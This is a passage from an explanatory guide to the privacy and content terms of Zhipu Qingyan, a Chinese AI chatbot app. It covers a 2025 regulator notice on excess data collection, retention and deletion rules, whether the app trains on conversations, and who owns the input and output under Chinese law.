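This declaration looks too short, because the same listing advertises video calls and answers to photographed questions. Apple counts data as collected if the developer can access it for longer than it takes to answer the request. A chatbot that stores conversations on its servers and registers people by phone number would normally have to declare both. Apple publishes what developers tell it, so the privacy policy is the better guide if the two differ.

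The *Privacy Policy* of Z.ai, Zhipu's overseas service, shows how long a realistic list of collected data can be. The policy lists email addresses, prompts, images, device details, advertising identifiers, browsing history and a location inferred from the IP address. Z.ai's error logs may also include any content present when an error occurred.

Chinese law requires a company to tell users why it collects each type of data. A company can easily justify microphone access for voice calls, but access to the phone's contacts would be much harder to justify, since "improving our services" wouldn't explain why a chatbot needs them.

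The policy should also have separate rules for children under 14, whose data a company may process only with a parent's or guardian's consent. Zhipu Qingyan is rated 13+ on the App Store, so some 13-year-olds can presumably download it.

### The May 2025 notice

Testers sometimes find that an app collects more data than its privacy policy describes. On 20 May 2025, a testing centre under China's Ministry of Public Security reported 35 apps, including Zhipu Qingyan, for illegally collecting and using personal information. According to MLex's *Chinese AI startup Kimi, Zhipu among 35 apps cited for data-protection violations* (2025), Zhipu collected more data than users had authorised.

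Kimi, a rival chatbot from Moonshot AI, was found to have a different fault. It collected personal information that had no direct link to its functions. For example, a chatbot that reads the list of other apps on a phone without the user's agreement has the fault found in Zhipu Qingyan. If the user agreed but the chatbot doesn't need the list, it has Kimi's fault. A company that needs the data can fix the first fault by asking properly, but asking doesn't fix the second, because Article 11 bans collecting unnecessary information.

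Zhipu's fault, going beyond users' authorisation, was the most common one in the batch. Bird & Bird's *China Cybersecurity and Data Protection* (2025), a law firm's newsletter, counts 18 apps with this fault and 12 that collected information unrelated to their functions or collected it at a frequency unrelated to them. Chinese authorities publicly named more than 1,100 apps and software kits in 2025, according to a CAC report covered in 中国科技网's *违规收集使用个人信息 去年超千款App等被通报* (2026).

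The tests covered apps on Yingyongbao, Tencent's Android app store, between 16 April and 15 May. These details come from the OECD's *35 AI Chat Apps, Including Zhipu Qingyan and Kimi* (2025), an AI-generated entry in a database of AI incidents, so they are worth checking against the notice. Neither the OECD entry nor MLex's summary gives the app's version.

They don't specify which data Zhipu took either, so the finding is hard to weigh. Collecting either a device number or an address book without disclosing it would count as going beyond authorisation, but most users would care far more about the address book. It is also unclear how many users were affected, and whether the data went to Zhipu or to another company whose code was built into the app.

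内蒙古新闻网's *35款违法违规收集使用个人信息的移动应用被通报* (2026) reproduces a later notice from the same centre, which named a different set of 35 apps in July 2026. For ordinary apps, the notice lists the version and the store, but only the category of fault. It also reports that 11 of the 40 apps in the previous batch failed a retest and that app stores removed them.

Readers can therefore look for Zhipu Qingyan's retest in the centre's next notice after May 2025. Any response from Zhipu should be read alongside that notice, since a promise to fix the problem is weaker evidence than a pass. The app was still in Apple's store in May 2026, but this doesn't show whether the problem was fixed, because the centre had tested an Android version. Zhipu's statement to investors that it had received no penalties under China's AI rules doesn't show this either, because the rules on personal information are separate.

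Users with a recent iPhone or Android phone can do a rough check by looking at which apps have used the camera, microphone or location. If Zhipu Qingyan used the microphone on a day when the user only typed, that needs an explanation. These records don't show what the app sent to Zhipu, so finding no unexpected use doesn't prove that the app handled data properly.

### Who receives the data, and how long they keep it

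The table sets out what to look for in the rest of the policy, with Z.ai's answers for comparison only.

| Question | What Chinese law requires | Z.ai's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Who receives the data? | If another company will decide how to use it: that company's name and contact details, the purpose, the type of data, and the user's separate consent | Affiliates, suppliers such as Google Analytics, possible buyers or investors, and authorities |
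| Where is it stored? | In China, for operators of critical infrastructure and companies that handle very large amounts of personal data; sending data abroad has further conditions | Generally in Singapore |
| How long is it kept? | No longer than the purpose needs, unless another law sets a period | As long as the account exists, and longer for legal or business reasons |
| Can users delete it? | Yes, for example when they withdraw consent or the purpose has ended | Yes, either single conversations or the whole account |

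Z.ai's answer on recipients would be a poor model for the Chinese app because it gives only categories, "affiliates" and "service providers", so users can't tell which companies to ask about their data. Apps in China commonly fail to disclose recipients and retention periods. Bird & Bird reports that another state body, the National Computer Virus Emergency Response Centre, found both problems among the 128 apps it named in May 2025.

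Z.ai's retention terms are also vague. One of its business reasons for keeping data is "improving and developing our Services", which has no obvious end date. If Zhipu Qingyan's policy has a similar phrase, users should check whether the policy also gives a specific period, such as 30 days after account closure.

Users may have trouble finding this information in a Chinese chatbot's policy. *我国生成式人工智能App隐私政策研究* (2025), a study of the privacy policies of nine generative AI apps in China, found that some policies were too long and poorly structured, and that poor readability, weak compliance and low transparency were common. The abstract doesn't name the nine apps, so readers would need the full article's list to confirm whether Zhipu Qingyan was among them. Even if it was, a finding about "some" of the nine may not apply to it.

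### Deleting conversations and closing the account

A good policy covers deletion from both the user's screen and the company's servers. Under Z.ai's policy, a deleted conversation leaves the user's history immediately and is "automatically deleted from our back-end", but Z.ai doesn't give a deadline for the back-end deletion. If a user has broken its rules, Z.ai keeps the data for as long as it needs to deal with the breach.

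China's Cybersecurity Law requires companies to keep network logs for at least six months, so some records will remain regardless of the privacy policy. When a legal retention period prevents deletion, the company may store and protect the data but must stop using it for anything else.

Closing an account by choice is usually final. Z.ai's users can't reactivate a closed account or recover anything in it. It's sensible to assume the same of Zhipu Qingyan and save important conversations first. Deleting the app doesn't close the account or delete its data.

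Regulators test whether apps let users close their accounts. The July 2026 notice named five apps that had no effective way to do this. Under the official method for identifying violations by apps, a company that handles closure requests manually must finish within 15 working days.

A user who gets no answer may need a copy of the request, such as a dated screenshot, to take the company to court. Bird & Bird report that China's Supreme People's Court said in a May 2025 Q&A that people must ask the company to see or copy their data before going to court, and can sue if it refuses.

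### Whether conversations train the models

The Interim Measures don't ban training on users' conversations. Article 7 requires a provider to have consent, or another legal basis, for any personal information in its training data. The Basic Safety Requirements add more practical conditions for a company that trains on what users type:

- It must have a record of the user's authorisation.
- It must give users a convenient way to refuse, such as a setting or a voice command.
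- If it uses a setting, users should be able to reach it from the main screen in no more than four clicks.
- It must tell users prominently that it is collecting their input, and how to stop this.

The 2024 document gives a limit of four clicks as an example of a convenient way to opt out. The app passes if a user taps the profile picture, then "Settings", then "Privacy", then "Help improve the model". It fails if the switch is inside another menu called "More", which adds a fifth tap. Because the limit is an example, it doesn't expressly rule out opting out by email, but a form and an identity check would be hard to call convenient compared with four taps. The limit needs to be checked against the newer national standard.

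There is some weak evidence that Zhipu trains on conversations by default. A table comparing seven AI companies in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator User Privacy* (2025) lists Zhipu as doing so. The institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, cites a source for each of the other six companies but none for Zhipu, and it doesn't say which Zhipu product it means. The table is also out of date on Anthropic, which it lists as not training on chats unless users opt in. Anthropic reversed that policy in July 2026, according to Incogni's *Gen AI and LLM Data Privacy Ranking 2026* (2026).

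Incogni's review is more detailed, though the company sells privacy services and so has an interest in making people worry about privacy. Incogni found that most of the 13 chatbots it examined use consumer conversations for training by default. Z.ai was one of the unclear cases, because its policy confirms that it trains models but does not make clear whether it uses users' conversations. Incogni also found no working opt-out for Z.ai, only a general right to object to data processing.

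None of this establishes what Zhipu Qingyan does with users' data and content. It is safest to assume that the app trains on conversations until its policy or a setting shows otherwise.

Users who want to refuse training should do so before typing anything sensitive. Incogni found that none of the 13 platforms would remove data that had already gone into a model, so deleting a conversation may come too late. Users should also check what else the switch does, because on Google's Gemini, for example, turning off training also stops the app from saving new chats.

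Zhipu plans to offer "no data retention" on the platform where companies pay to use its models, according to China Daily's *Zhipu AI ramps up efforts for data privacy* (2026). Z.ai already tells its API customers that it doesn't store what they send or receive. Neither promise covers chats in the consumer app. The surest way for individuals to keep their data from Zhipu is to run one of its downloadable models on their own computer, though that takes a decent machine and some technical skill.

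### Who has rights in the input and the output

Privacy law protects personal information, but much of what people paste into a chatbot isn't personal. Zhipu's developer-platform agreement gives Zhipu a free, permanent licence to users' non-personal content. If the app agreement has a similar clause, a novelist who pastes in an unpublished chapter keeps the copyright but can't charge Zhipu for using the text and apparently can never withdraw permission.

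A diary is mostly personal information, so the licence wouldn't cover it at first. But Chinese law doesn't treat anonymised information as personal, so Zhipu could argue that the licence applies once it has removed everything that identifies the writer.

A licence like this can also conflict with a training opt-out, because a user who switches off training may still have granted a permanent right to use the same text. I think the opt-out should take precedence, because the company offered it as a specific choice and courts should resolve the ambiguity in the user's favour, but it would be better if the agreement included a clause to that effect.

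Users can check who owns the AI's output. 张惠彬 and 柳森 (2024), in *产业驱动下的契约设计*, sort user agreements in China and the United States into those that give ownership of AI output to the user and those that give it to the platform. They prefer settling ownership by contract to waiting for legislation, but warn that the terms can easily become unfair because platforms want profit and have the stronger position. They therefore want the agreements checked for legal compliance.

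An ownership clause can only divide up rights that exist. The Beijing Internet Court ruled in November 2023 that a picture made with AI was protected by copyright and that the user was its author, because he had made enough of his own choices in the prompts and settings. A user who types "draw a cat" has a much weaker claim to copyright, even if the agreement gives them ownership of the picture.

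The developer-platform agreement makes users responsible for copyright problems with the output, even when they own it. For example, if a bakery generates a logo that closely resembles a famous cartoon character, it could own the logo under its contract with Zhipu and still face a copyright claim from the character's owner.

Tencent's chatbot Yuanbao is a consumer app under the same Chinese law as Zhipu Qingyan. Tencent revised Yuanbao's terms in March 2025, after users objected to the broad rights it claimed over their content. This suggests that companies claim such rights largely by commercial choice and can change them quickly when enough people complain. It also means that an old screenshot of a clause proves little about the current terms. Anyone who plans to sell work made with Zhipu Qingyan should save a dated copy of the agreement on the day they make the work.
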